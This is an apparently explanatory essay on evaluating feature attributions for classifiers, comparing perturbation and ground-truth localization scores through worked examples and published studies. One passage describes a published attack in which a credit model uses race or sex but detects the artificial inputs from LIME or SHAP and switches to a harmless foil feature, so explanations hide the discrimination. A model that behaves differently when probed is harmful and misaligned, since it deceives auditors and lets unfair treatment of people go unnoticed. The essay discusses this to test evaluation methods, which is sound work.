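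Networks with the same accuracy can have different attributions. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 text classifiers per dataset that differed only in random seed. They kept sets of 100 with equivalent accuracy and explained their predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation. Then they measured how well each model's attribution for a text correlated with the average attribution from the other models.

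In Loncour and colleagues' simplest task, sentences in one class contained the name "John" and those in the other contained "James". The correlations were close to 1 for both classes. The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The models could still learn the task perfectly, but the correlation for the second class fell to about 0.7. The researchers also found a difference between classes on a real task, separating news articles from opinion pieces.

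Retraining may likewise change the attributions for one class more than the other in the synthetic time series. Class 0, with its weaker or shorter pattern, resembles a class that the model recognises partly by what is missing. If its attributions vary more between trainings, so will its average scores, and part of any gap between the classes will be specific to one training run. We can't estimate the size of this effect here from results on text classifiers with a different attribution method.

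Training randomness is unlikely to explain the whole ResNet pattern, though. Baer and colleagues trained a separate ResNet for each dataset, and at least five of them had the same reversal. Random effects from separate training runs would probably have varied in direction. But repeated training could easily change the result for a single dataset, especially where the gap is narrow, as it is for InceptionTime on Length-Trend.

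### Do the gaps reflect real differences in quality?

Both scores differed between classes, and Baer and colleagues infer that these differences reflect real differences in attribution quality, not just a flaw in perturbation tests. If only DS had differed, the replacement value would have been the most likely cause. But AUC-PR uses no replacement value, so its class gaps must have another source.

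For most datasets, the class with the better perturbation score had the worse precision-recall score, so the inference is not persuasive. If both scores measure the same quality, at least one must be wrong about which class is better. Both gaps can be real only if the scores measure different qualities, in which case neither confirms the other.

Replacing the perturbed values with zeros instead of Gaussian noise doesn't change the network or its attributions, so it can't change the quality of the attributions. Yet for InceptionTime on Amplitude-Trend, class 1 led on DS by 0.03 with noise and by 0.52 with zeros. On Length-Trend, class 0 led by 0.16 with noise, but class 1 led by 0.12 with zeros. The test therefore caused most of the 0.52 gap on Amplitude-Trend and determined which class led on Length-Trend.

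This fits the explanation in Baer and colleagues' earlier study of real datasets, that class gaps in DS come from values a network has learned to associate with a class. The explanation fits less well for ResNet on Amplitude-Sine, where class 0 led by 0.30 with noise and by 0.55 with zeros, although removing the pattern should make a series look more like class 0 and so protect that class's predictions.

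The gaps in AUC-PR are more likely to be real. The score depends only on the attribution's ranking and the mask, and in the amplitude datasets the window is equally long in both classes. A pattern twice as strong also stands out more from the noise. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients tends to give larger values larger attributions, even if the gradients don't change. The attributions for class 1 then do locate the window better, but that doesn't mean they describe what the network used more accurately.

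A low AUC-PR may not mean a worse attribution either. Baer later warned that generating the data can introduce other systematic differences between classes, which a network may use instead of the planted pattern.

By March 2026, Baer and colleagues had become more cautious. They described perturbation and localization scores as two indirect estimates of how well an explanation captures what drives a model's predictions, each with its own assumptions and possible failures. They cited the synthetic experiments as evidence that the two scores can disagree about the same explanation. This is a better reading of the results because it doesn't require the gap between classes in either score to reflect a difference in explanation quality.

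## How can one attribution score well on one measure and badly on the other?

An attribution that describes a model exactly can do well on the degradation score (DS) and badly on precision-recall, or the other way round. The worked example shows how this happens, using two made-up series and a made-up model small enough to work through by hand.

### A worked example

Each series has eight steps, with a raised level in steps 1 and 2, which are the feature window. The level is 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1, and the other six steps are noise. The model adds up all eight values and subtracts 3 to get its logit for class 1:

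$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_8 - 3$$

The logit for class 0 is $-z_1$, and a logit $z$ corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 series | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 each |
| Contribution to class 0 | −1 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 each |
| Class 1 series | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 each |
| Contribution to class 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 each |

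The model classifies both series correctly, with a probability of 0.881 for class 0 and 0.993 for class 1. Because the model only adds, each step's contribution is unambiguous once you take zero as the baseline. It is the amount the logit would lose if you set that step to zero. Integrated Gradients and Feature Occlusion, applied to the logit, would both return exactly the numbers in the table.

Now replace steps with zeros one at a time, stopping after two because the window has two steps. Baer and colleagues used the same stopping rule in their synthetic experiments. The probability of the correct class becomes:

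| | Start | One step altered | Two steps altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0, MoRF | 0.881 | 0.622 | 0.269 |
| Class 0, LeRF | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.982 |
| Class 1, MoRF | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.731 |
| Class 1, LeRF | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.982 |

DS is (0.331 + 0.713) / 2, or about 0.52, for class 0, and (0.036 + 0.251) / 2, or about 0.14, for class 1. Precision-recall is perfect for class 1, where the two highest-ranked steps are the window, but poor for class 0, where the two highest-ranked steps are noise and the window comes last. Neither attribution contains an error, yet each class scores better on a different measure, as happened with ResNet in the published experiment.

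Changing the test changes the size of the gap between the classes:

| Version of the test | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DS as above | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Ranking by absolute size | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Logits instead of probabilities | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| All eight steps altered | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| DS rescaled between the worst and best possible orders | 1 | 1 |

The gap disappears if the run continues to the end. The class 1 prediction starts out so confident that two alterations barely lower it. Most of its fall comes later, so a test that stops at the window length misses most of the fall.

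The last row is based on an idea from *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024). For a given model and input, the method searches for the orders of alteration that give the best and worst scores, then places the attribution's score on the scale between them. For an additive model, sorting by exact contributions always gives the best order, so both classes get 1.

Edin and colleagues illustrate the problem with two four-feature linear models. With exact attributions, comprehensiveness was 0.75 for the model that spread its weight across the features and 0.90 for the one that relied mainly on a single feature. When they rescaled the scores of real language models, the ranking of the models often changed, but the ranking of attribution methods within a model mostly didn't. Rescaling is therefore more useful for comparing classes or models than for choosing a method. It also takes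 a lot of computation. Even in their faster search, the number of model runs grows with the square of the input length, so a series of 150 steps would need roughly 110,000 runs to find both limits at their usual setting.

Adding up a whole series is a reasonable way to classify it. On raw Amplitude-Level series, the sums would centre on 60 for class 0 and 120 for class 1, with a standard deviation of about 12, so a threshold of 90 would classify about 99% correctly. But Baer and colleagues standardised the series first. If they standardised each series separately, as their description suggests, every sum became zero and their networks must have used something else. The example shows that the two scores can disagree without anyone making a mistake, but not why they disagreed in those networks.

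### A feature that both classes share

Both classes contain the raised level, but any positive value pushes the model toward class 1. A level of 1 therefore counts against class 0, even in a class 0 series. A signed ranking puts the window last, so precision-recall scores a correct attribution as if it had missed the pattern. DS is not misleading here, because setting the window to zero raises the class 0 probability from 0.881 to 0.982, as the negative contributions predict.

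*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., 2025) calls this the "Sign issue" and shows that it also arises with many classes. Suppose the logits of classes A and B both start at zero, and a feature adds 1 to A's logit and 2 to B's. The probability of A falls from 0.50 to 0.27, although its logit rises. Cai and colleagues prove that a feature gets a negative attribution for A's probability whenever its effect on A's logit is positive but weaker than a kind of average of its effects on the other classes' logits.

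They use the result to explain why many popular attribution methods had done no better than a random ranking on ROAR, the test that removes top-ranked features and retrains the network. In an amplitude dataset, removing the top-ranked steps would erase the pattern from class 1 series, where its attributions are positive, but leave it in class 0 series, where they are negative. A retrained network could then separate the classes by checking whether there is any pattern, so its accuracy would stay high and the attribution would look poor. In one example, Cai and colleagues removed the 90% of features with the largest absolute Integrated Gradients attributions, and the retrained network's accuracy was 6% lower than after random removal.

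Ranking by absolute size is the obvious test for a shared feature, but it only partly fixes the problem. In the worked example, it moves the class 0 window only from last place to third and fourth, because the two noise steps at −1.5 contribute more than a level of 1. It can also lower perturbation scores. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) measured the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves on three image datasets, using networks that had seen perturbed images in training, and found that signed attributions consistently scored higher than unsigned ones. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) compares a third option, which sets negative attributions to zero. For the class 0 series, that would leave six of the eight steps tied.

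When you know where the window is, removing all of it at once is more informative. If the probability of the explained class then rises, the model uses the window as evidence for the other class, and a low precision-recall score is no reason to reject the attribution.

The choice of baseline also affects localization. A baseline of zero compares each series with one that has no pattern. To explain why the model chose class 0 over class 1, you might instead use a baseline halfway between them, with 1.5 in the window and zero elsewhere. Each window step then contributes +0.5 to the correct class in both series. The two window steps rank third and fourth in class 0, but in class 1 they tie with four noise steps, behind two others. Class 0 now has the better localization, although the model and the series haven't changed.

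#### When a class is the default

A model may predict class 0 without using the class 0 pattern. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes this problem for networks that classify graphs. A network can output class 0 by default and switch to class 1 only when it finds the class 1 motif. Attribution methods should then not highlight the class 0 motif, because the network never uses it. The model in the worked example also has a default, since it gives class 0 a probability of 0.953 when the input is a row of zeros.

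A model can also use the fact that something is missing from a particular place as evidence. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* gives the example of pictures with a watermark on the top or bottom edge, depending on the class. A model could recognise the class with the bottom watermark by its empty top edge, so the paper recommends a mask that covers both edges for every picture.

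The masks in the length datasets leave out some of the evidence for class 0. A class 0 pattern lasts 30 steps and a class 1 pattern lasts 60, so the empty steps just after a short pattern are good evidence for class 0. The class 0 mask covers only the 30 steps with the pattern, so an attribution that correctly marked the empty steps would lose precision.

### Saturated predictions

The model is more certain about the class 1 series, and this alone lowers its DS. Altering the top-ranked step lowers the class 1 logit by 2, but the probability falls only from 0.993 to 0.953. In class 0, altering the top-ranked step lowers the logit by 1.5, but the probability falls from 0.881 to 0.622. Using the drop in probability to measure evidence would therefore make the class 0 step seem more important.

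Switching to logits shows how much of a gap comes from saturation. You can recover a logit from a recorded probability $q$ as $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, unless the software has rounded $q$ to exactly 1. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) used this formula to distinguish between image crops that all had probabilities close to 100%.

In the worked example, class 0 scores 3.6 times as high as class 1 on probabilities but only 1.7 times as high on logits. Saturation therefore explains part of the gap, and the rest comes from differences between the series. The class 0 series contains strong evidence on both sides, so its contributions range from 1.5 to −1, while those in class 1 range only from 2 to 0.5. Altering steps from opposite ends of the ranking makes more difference when their contributions are further apart.

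In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) encountered saturation when explaining detectors of fake images, because good detectors gave fakes probabilities near 1. An initial analysis with deletion curves ranked the results in the opposite order to every other measure in the study. Biswas then divided each image into 64 patches, removed them one at a time, and calculated the rank correlation between the patches' attributed importance and the resulting changes in probability. Across 20 methods of generating fakes, this correlation was higher where the detector was better at spotting them (r = 0.94).

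The rank correlation avoids saturation because every removal starts from the same prediction. Converting logits to probabilities changes the sizes of the effects but not their order. In the worked example, the correlation would be 1 for both classes. But a test that removes one patch at a time can't detect two patches that can substitute for each other.

### Redundant cues

Suppose a model outputs 0.95 if there is a spike in step 1 or step 2, and 0.05 otherwise. The series has both spikes and an attribution ranks them first, so precision-recall is perfect. Removing one spike doesn't change the output, so the MoRF probabilities after one and two alterations are 0.95 and 0.05. The LeRF probability stays at 0.95, which makes DS 0.45. If the model needed both spikes, its output would fall to 0.05 at the first alteration and DS would be 0.90. The attribution would still rank the steps in the same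 order, so DS would be misleading about its quality.

Edin and colleagues calculate how much redundancy lowers the highest possible comprehensiveness score. In their example, the model uses two pairs of features. One pair contributes 0.7 of the output and the other contributes 0.3. If either feature in a pair is enough to produce that pair's full contribution, no ranking can score above 0.6. If the model needs both features in a pair, the maximum is 0.925.

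An attribution method may also report just enough evidence for the prediction instead of all of it. Suppose it ranks step 1 first and step 2 last, which is defensible because step 1 alone is sufficient. In either order of alteration, one spike remains until the end, so DS is zero. Schwenke and Atzmueller point out that such a minimal explanation flattens the MoRF drop, and they rely instead on LeRF, where the prediction should survive for as long as possible. The LeRF curve here is ideal even though the attribution has missed half the window. Whether the attribution deserves a good score depends on whether it was meant to find sufficient evidence or all the evidence.

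Group removal can detect redundancy. Remove each cue separately, then both together, and compare the losses:

$$\text{interaction} = \text{loss}_{1,2} - \text{loss}_1 - \text{loss}_2$$

The interaction is the loss from removing both spikes minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone. It is 0.90 when either spike is enough and −0.90 when the model needs both. However, confident predictions can produce a false positive. In the class 1 series from the worked example, removing either window step alone lowers the probability by 0.04, while removing both lowers it by 0.26. The steps look redundant, although the model adds their effects. On the logit scale, the losses are 2, 2 and 4, so the interaction is zero. Running the test on logits therefore avoids this false positive.

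A series of 150 steps has 11,175 pairs of steps, and many cues span more than one step. The synthetic sine patterns repeat every ten steps, so a 60-step window contains six cycles. If any one cycle is enough for the network, removing pairs of steps won't show that it relies on the wave. Removing whole cycles, and then the whole window, would be a better test.

### Sparse markers

A network may need only a small part of the planted pattern. Consider two networks that read a 150-step series containing a 60-step window. One uses ten of the window's steps equally, and the other uses all sixty. Exact attributions for them would get these scores if the test altered the whole series:

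| Steps the network uses | DS | Normalised AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The scores rank the two attributions in opposite orders, though both attributions are correct. AUC-PR penalises the first for leaving out steps that its network ignores. DS penalises the second because its network has more evidence to lose. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* says of planted motifs that you shouldn't expect an explanation to recover the whole motif if part of it is enough for the output.

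Altering all the low-ranked steps in the window together tests whether low recall comes from an error in the attribution. If the logit hardly moves, the prediction didn't depend on those steps. The network might still have been able to use them as a backup, which can be tested by altering only the ten high-ranked steps. If the prediction then collapses, those ten steps were necessary.

#### Edges of a level shift

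An attribution can correctly mark the steps a network uses and still score badly on both precision and recall if the network reads only the edges of a raised level. Suppose the level lasts from step 41 to step 100, and the ground-truth mask covers those steps. A jump is a difference between neighbouring values, so the network must compare step 40 with step 41 and step 100 with step 101. Two of these four steps, 40 and 101, are outside the mask. If an attribution marks all four and ranks the rest at random, its normalised AUC-PR is barely above zero.

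DS is low for a different reason. If you set step 41 to zero, the jump just moves to step 42. Altering the steps at both edges shortens a 60-step level to 58 steps, and a network that distinguishes 60 steps from 30 should still make the same prediction. Both scores would therefore make the attribution look useless, although it marks exactly what the network uses.

Altering a group of steps also gives a clearer result here. Replacing steps 41 to 70 with background noise halves the length of the level, so a network that measures the distance between the edges should switch classes. Replacing only the middle of the level with new noise around the same height leaves both edges in place, so the prediction should stay the same.

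### Patterns that no single step carries

Some evidence lies in the relationship between steps. Take eight steps in a ring, so that step 8 is next to step 1. A fast series alternates between 1 and −1. A slow series has four 1s followed by four −1s, and either series can start anywhere in its cycle. Each step is then equally likely to be 1 or −1 in both classes, so no single value gives any information about the class. A model can still separate them perfectly by multiplying neighbours, with this logit for the fast class:

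$$z = -(x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + \dots + x_8x_1)$$

The logit is 8 for a fast series and −4 for a slow one. For the fast series, Integrated Gradients gives every step a contribution of exactly 1, so the attribution is complete but ranks all steps equally. Altering steps 1, 3, 5 and 7 removes all eight products, while altering steps 1 to 4 leaves three. Both orders are consistent with the attribution, so the perturbation curve depends on how the software breaks ties.

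The Gradients method gives slopes that alternate between 2 and −2. Every step matters equally, but a signed ranking puts half of them at the bottom. Ranking by absolute value corrects this. If the wave filled only a window of a longer series, equal attributions across that window could earn a perfect AUC-PR. They would show where the evidence is, but not that it is the wave's speed. AUC-PR can't detect that omission because the mask records only locations.

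If rearranging the steps changes the logit a lot, the evidence is in the order of the values. For example, reordering the fast series into four 1s and four −1s keeps every value but lowers the logit from 8 to −4.

Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *Post-Hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance*, tested Integrated Gradients, DeepLift, Kernel SHAP and LIME on simulated time series. The methods systematically failed when the class depended on a property such as the dominant frequency or trend rather than on a region in time.

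Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, built a network by hand so they would know how it worked. It classified waves as having a frequency of around 1 or 4 cycles per second. One filter let slow waves through and the other let fast waves through, and the network averaged each filter's output. Integrated Gradients over time steps highlighted points at regular intervals, which didn't make the network's rule clear. Kechris and colleagues then calculated Integrated Gradients over the wave's frequency components. Only the component at 1 cycle per second contributed for the slow wave, and only the one at 4 for the fast wave. Both versions explain the same output and satisfy completeness, but only the frequency version matches how the network works.

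You may need both time and frequency attributions. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) uses the uncertainty principle, which limits how concentrated a signal can be in time and frequency at once. If a model's time and frequency attributions are together more concentrated than the principle allows, they can't be two views of the same explanation. The paper found such violations across several network types and attribution methods. A perturbation test can remove frequency components instead of time steps.

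### Which mechanisms fit the published results?

Baer and colleagues showed that the two scores can favour opposite classes, but they didn't isolate any of the mechanisms above. They also didn't try absolute rankings, logits or removing whole groups.

The localization results are partly consistent with shared features. Class 0 had the lower AUC-PR in seven of the eight datasets, as expected if the networks treated a strong or long pattern as evidence for class 1. But the class 0 window ranks last in the worked example, while the published class 0 averages were above zero in every dataset. Negative attributions may have lowered those averages, but they can't have dominated the rankings.

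Saturation fits some of the ResNet results. On Length-Sine, with zeros as the replacement value, Feature Occlusion had an average DS of 0.621 for class 0 and 0.019 for class 1. InceptionTime was just as accurate on that dataset, but its class 1 average was 0.362. The paper doesn't report how confident the networks were, so it is unclear whether ResNet's predictions were more saturated than InceptionTime's.

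Several of ResNet's class 1 averages were below zero, even for Integrated Gradients. Saturation also can't explain these negative scores, because it shrinks the gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves at each step but never reverses it. Exact attributions for a purely additive model can't produce a negative DS either when features are replaced with zeros. Something else must have contributed, such as interactions between steps, errors in the attributions or the class associations of the replacement value.

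Baer and colleagues propose only one of these mechanisms, sparse markers, as a likely explanation for the low scores on the two level datasets. Redundancy is possible wherever a pattern repeats or lasts a long time, but the published averages contain no specific sign of it. Relationships between steps must matter in the length datasets, since you can't tell from a single value how long a pattern lasts. None of the datasets tests frequency, because the sine waves have the same period in both classes.

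Some of these possibilities would take little computation to check. Converting the recorded probabilities to logits and recalculating AUC-PR from absolute attributions require no new model runs, and removing the whole window takes one extra run per series. The most useful place to start would be ResNet on class 1 of Amplitude-Sine, where DS was close to zero for Integrated Gradients. If the logit collapses when the entire sine wave is removed, the network relied on the window and the stepwise test failed to detect it. If the logit hardly changes, the network may have recognised the class from something outside the mask.

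## Can the ground truth be wrong about the model?

A ground-truth score is evidence about a network only if the network used the planted pattern. Baer warns that even an accurate network may not have used it, because of shortcut learning, where a network learns a clue that works on the training data but isn't the one the designer intended.

### A clue left by standardisation

If Baer and colleagues standardised each synthetic series separately, as seems likely, they subtracted that series' own mean and divided by its own standard deviation. In the raw data, the noise outside the window follows the same distribution in both classes. But a stronger or longer pattern changes the mean or spread of the whole series, so standardising shifts or shrinks the surrounding noise by a different amount in each class. The approximate results are:

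| Dataset and class | Mean inside window | Mean outside | Standard deviation outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude-Level, class 0 | 0.54 | −0.36 | 0.90 |
| Amplitude-Level, class 1 | 0.86 | −0.57 | 0.71 |
| Length-Level, class 0 | 1.25 | −0.31 | 0.78 |
| Length-Level, class 1 | 0.86 | −0.57 | 0.71 |
| Amplitude-Sine, class 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Amplitude-Sine, class 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

For Amplitude-Level, a classifier that saw only the 90 steps outside the window could identify the class from their spread about 95% of the time. An attribution that correctly marked those steps would score badly on AUC-PR, because the mask labels them all as irrelevant.

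Standardising also changes the pattern in Length-Level. The raw level has the same height in both classes, but after standardising, the short level is higher than the long one. A network could then classify the series by height without measuring how long the level lasts, which weakens the argument that the networks had to use the distance between the two jumps.

Nobody has shown that the networks used either clue, though Baer and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn from patterns the researchers didn't design. One could test this by pasting the standardised window from a class 1 series into the background of a class 0 series. If the network predicts class 1, it relies mainly on the pattern, but if it predicts class 0, the mask marks the wrong region for that network. In future experiments, standardising every series with one mean and one standard deviation from the whole training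 set would remove the clue.

### Accurate graph networks that ignore the motif

The best-documented cases come from graph networks, which classify sets of nodes joined by edges. Researchers plant a small motif in a larger random graph and use it as the ground-truth mask.

In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) trained three kinds of graph network on four such datasets, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. In one dataset, class 1 graphs contain a five-node "house" and class 0 graphs contain a five-node ring. The house has one more edge than the ring, so the average number of edges per node is 2.08 in class 1 and 2 in class 0. A network can therefore classify every graph by counting edges, without recognising a house.

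Fontanesi and colleagues made a second mask, which marked the well-connected nodes that raise this average. They then scored the Integrated Gradients attributions against both masks, using the ROC area:

| Network | Planted motif | Well-connected nodes |
|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| GIN | 1.000 | 0.412 |
| GC | 0.893 | 0.958 |

Integrated Gradients seems to work much better on GIN than on GESN if we judge it only by the planted motif. The second mask suggests that the attributions were correct for both networks, and that GESN had learned to count edges.

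This evidence is partly circular, because Fontanesi and colleagues used attributions to find out what the networks had learned. On a dataset with a planted grid, Integrated Gradients matched the second mask better than the first for GIN (1.000 versus 0.863), while CAM matched it worse (0.822 versus 0.954). The two methods therefore pointed to different rules for the same network. Adding an edge elsewhere in a ring graph would test the rule directly, because a network that counts edges should then change its prediction.

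*DT+GNN* (2022) offers more direct evidence because its graph network is built from decision trees, whose rules people can read. When the network had to distinguish houses from rings, it learned only what a house is and treated rings as "not houses". The explanations were correct for houses but not for rings. The paper also criticises treating nitro groups as the correct explanation in MUTAG, a collection of real molecules, because every molecule in the collection contains one.

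Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) had already warned about such mismatches in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* lists two of their concerns besides default classes and redundant evidence. A trivial rule, such as marking the nearest nodes, may match the mask without using any information about the network. And if a network has learned the task badly, or its architecture leads it to use other evidence, a correct attribution will miss the motif.

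Faber and colleagues proposed three new synthetic ground-truth benchmarks designed to avoid these problems. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) describes one in which some nodes are "infected" and the correct explanation is the path from an infected node to the node being classified. Careful design like this makes a network more likely to use the marked evidence, but you still have to check that the trained network does.

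A wrong mask can also give a high score to a method that misses a fault in the model. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao et al. (2023) deliberately trained a biased network on graphs where the background tended to match the class. The attribution method PGExplainer still pointed to the motifs, much as it did for an unbiased network. It would score well against the planted mask but mislead a developer looking for the bias.

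### One answer key for every model

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, make this a general objection. If each input has one fixed ground-truth attribution, an attribution gets the same score whichever model it is supposed to explain. Suppose one network uses the planted window and another uses only the noise around it. An attribution that marks the window gets a perfect AUC-PR for both, although it is completely wrong about the second network.

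They propose three principles for scoring explanations:

- **Local contextualization:** the score should not always favour the same explanation when the input changes.
- **Model relativism:** the score should not always favour the same explanation when the model changes.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** the score should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

A planted mask satisfies the first principle because the window moves from series to series, and the third because the score is computed without querying the model, but it fails the second.

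For linear models, benchmarks often use the model's weights as the ground truth for every input, which violates the first principle. Rawal and colleagues argue that scores based on ranks and signs violate the second. A model with weights 0.99 and 0.01 depends almost entirely on its first feature, while one with weights 0.99 and 0.98 depends on both about equally. These scores rate any explanation the same for both models.

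In principle, a single ground truth is adequate for planted data if every accurate model has to use the same evidence. But the graph networks show that perfect accuracy isn't enough to establish that this condition holds.

#### Why perturbation scores fail too

Perturbation scores are also unacceptable under the third principle, because they depend on how the model responds to altered inputs that may be out-of-distribution. Rawal and colleagues add that these scores can favour particular attribution methods. If a score measures how well an attribution predicts the model's response to small random changes, a method defined to fit those responses as closely as possible will get the best score by construction. With Gaussian noise and squared error, that method is essentially LIME, and it becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks.

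The perturbation score PGI measures how much the output changes when you alter the top-ranked features, and PGU does the same for the bottom-ranked ones. PGI resembles the start of a MoRF run, and PGU resembles the start of a LeRF run. In a comparison on four datasets, both scores ranked random attributions surprisingly high.

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* reports that many graph networks that produce their own explanations can reach the best possible accuracy even when those explanations are unrelated to how they infer the labels. It also reports that most faithfulness scores can fail to detect this.

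### AXE: scoring by nearest neighbours

Rawal and colleagues' alternative is AXE, short for "ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation". It needs a dataset, the model's prediction for each input and an attribution for each input. For every input, it does the following:

1. Select the $n$ features with the largest absolute attributions.
2. Ignore all the other features in the dataset.
3. Find the $k$ inputs that are closest to this one on the selected features.
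4. Guess the model's prediction for this input from its predictions for those neighbours.
5. Check whether the guess matches the model's actual prediction.

AXE is the share of correct guesses. To avoid choosing one value of $n$, you can average the results over every possible number of features. The published algorithm has no step that excludes the input from its own neighbours. If you leave the input in and set $k=1$, the guess will nearly always be right, whatever the attribution.

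In the paper's illustration, the data form four clusters centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model predicts 1 whenever the first feature is positive. For the input (2, 2), the neighbours on the first feature come from the two clusters on the right, where the model always predicts 1, so guessing the model's prediction from them gives the correct answer. The neighbours on the second feature come from the two upper clusters, where the predictions are split evenly. AXE therefore gives a higher score to the attribution that ranks the first feature above the second. PGI is zero for both attributions unless its random changes are large enough to make the first feature negative.

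Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE against a published attack that hides discrimination. The attacked models use only a protected feature, race or sex, on realistic records. When they detect the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, they switch to a harmless "foil" feature, so the explanation names the foil. A good score should rank an explanation naming the protected feature above one naming the foil.

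The correct explanation got a better score than the false one in all ten cases on AXE, seven on PGI and three on PGU. For a German credit model designed to fool LIME, the correct explanation scored 1.00 and the false one 0.68 on AXE, compared with 0.03 and 0.15 on PGI. The degradation score compares both ends of the ranking, so subtracting PGU from PGI gives a rough idea of how it would do. The difference favors the correct explanation in seven of the ten cases, the same number as PGI alone.

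#### What AXE measures

AXE measures how well the selected features predict the model's outputs on a particular dataset. A feature can therefore score well because it correlates with what the model uses, even if the model doesn't use that feature. For example, if a credit model uses only race, and postcode matches race perfectly in the data, an explanation that selects postcode would get the same AXE score as one that selects race. The ten successes don't test this, because the attack targets methods that query the model on artificial inputs, which AXE never does.

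The follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions but may reach them differently. The paper argues that explanations should reveal these differences, whereas scoring against a fixed answer key favors the same explanation for every model in the set. It supports AXE with the same ten cases, in which the original and attacked models use the same protected feature on realistic records.

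But the only information AXE uses about a model is its predictions, so if two models make identical predictions on the dataset, AXE must give any explanation the same score for both. Suppose features A and B always have equal values, and one model uses A while the other uses B. AXE can't be used to determine which explanation belongs to which model. Distinguishing the models by their outputs requires an input where A and B differ, and the data contain no such input. In this case, the third principle rules out the test that the second one requires.

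AXE also doesn't transfer easily to the synthetic time series. Rawal and colleagues designed it for tables, where a column means the same thing in every row. If the pattern occupies steps 41 to 100 in one series, the same steps in another series may contain mostly noise. Comparing those steps would reveal little about the class, even if the attribution were perfect.

### A feature that only removes noise

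A mask based on class information can also be wrong about a model without any shortcut. Let $z$ be 1 for class 1 and −1 for class 0, and let $\eta$ be random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The model sees two features:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The model's logit for class 1 is $x_1 - x_2 = z$, so its predictions are always right. The feature $x_2$ is a suppressor variable. It contains no information about the class by itself, but the model needs it to cancel the noise in $x_1$. Setting $x_2$ to zero in every input lowers accuracy from 100% to about 69%.

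Suppose a class 1 input has $\eta = -3$, so $x_1 = -2$ and $x_2 = -3$. With zero as the baseline, Integrated Gradients on the logit gives $x_1$ a contribution of −2 and $x_2$ a contribution of 3. A signed ranking puts the suppressor first. The two kinds of score then disagree:

- Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the probability of class 1 from 0.73 to 0.12, while setting $x_1$ to zero raises it to 0.95. DS is 0.42, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a run of two steps.
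- A mask of class-related features contains only $x_1$, which the attribution ranks last, so it gets the lowest possible precision-recall score.

AXE with one feature agrees with the mask. Neighbours found using only $x_1$ can recover at most about 69% of the model's predictions, while those found using only $x_2$ do no better than chance.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in several papers that attributions should not credit suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Many popular methods did poorly on its benchmark by that standard. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that for linear models, several methods return the model's weights. Here the weights are 1 and −1, so the suppressor looks as important as the informative feature.

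They worry that people will misread the result. Suppose $x_1$ is a medical measurement that varies with room temperature, and $x_2$ is the temperature. A doctor who sees that temperature is "important" may conclude that it is related to the disease. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that attribution methods don't distinguish suppressors from confounders, which affect both the target and another feature. A confounder may mean that the model has learned a false association, while a suppressor may be improving the model's predictions.

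Others hold that an explanation must report what the model uses. Chen and colleagues' "true to the model" attributions and Rawal and colleagues' principle of model relativism both reflect this view. If the thermometer breaks, the model's predictions become unreliable, and an engineer whose attributions gave temperature no credit wouldn't know to check the thermometer.

The second view is more convincing for judging whether an attribution describes a model. The 2021 definition of importance doesn't mention the model, so the importance of $x_2$ would be the same even if the model ignored it. The definition also overlooks that $x_2$ determines the class exactly once you know $x_1$. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues are right about the danger of misreading, but you could reduce it by adding an explanation that the model uses temperature to correct the measurement, since a single attribution number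 can't express this.

Suppressors can easily arise in time series. If a sensor's baseline drifts between recordings, a network may have to measure the pattern's height relative to the background. The network then relies on the background, although the background doesn't differ between classes and lies outside the mask.

### Planting the model as well as the data

Setting a network's weights by hand avoids having to guess what it learned. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that pairs synthetic tabular datasets with small networks built this way. Each pair tests one kind of behaviour, like a unit test in software. For example, one network adds up weighted features, and in another, one feature can cancel the effect of a second.

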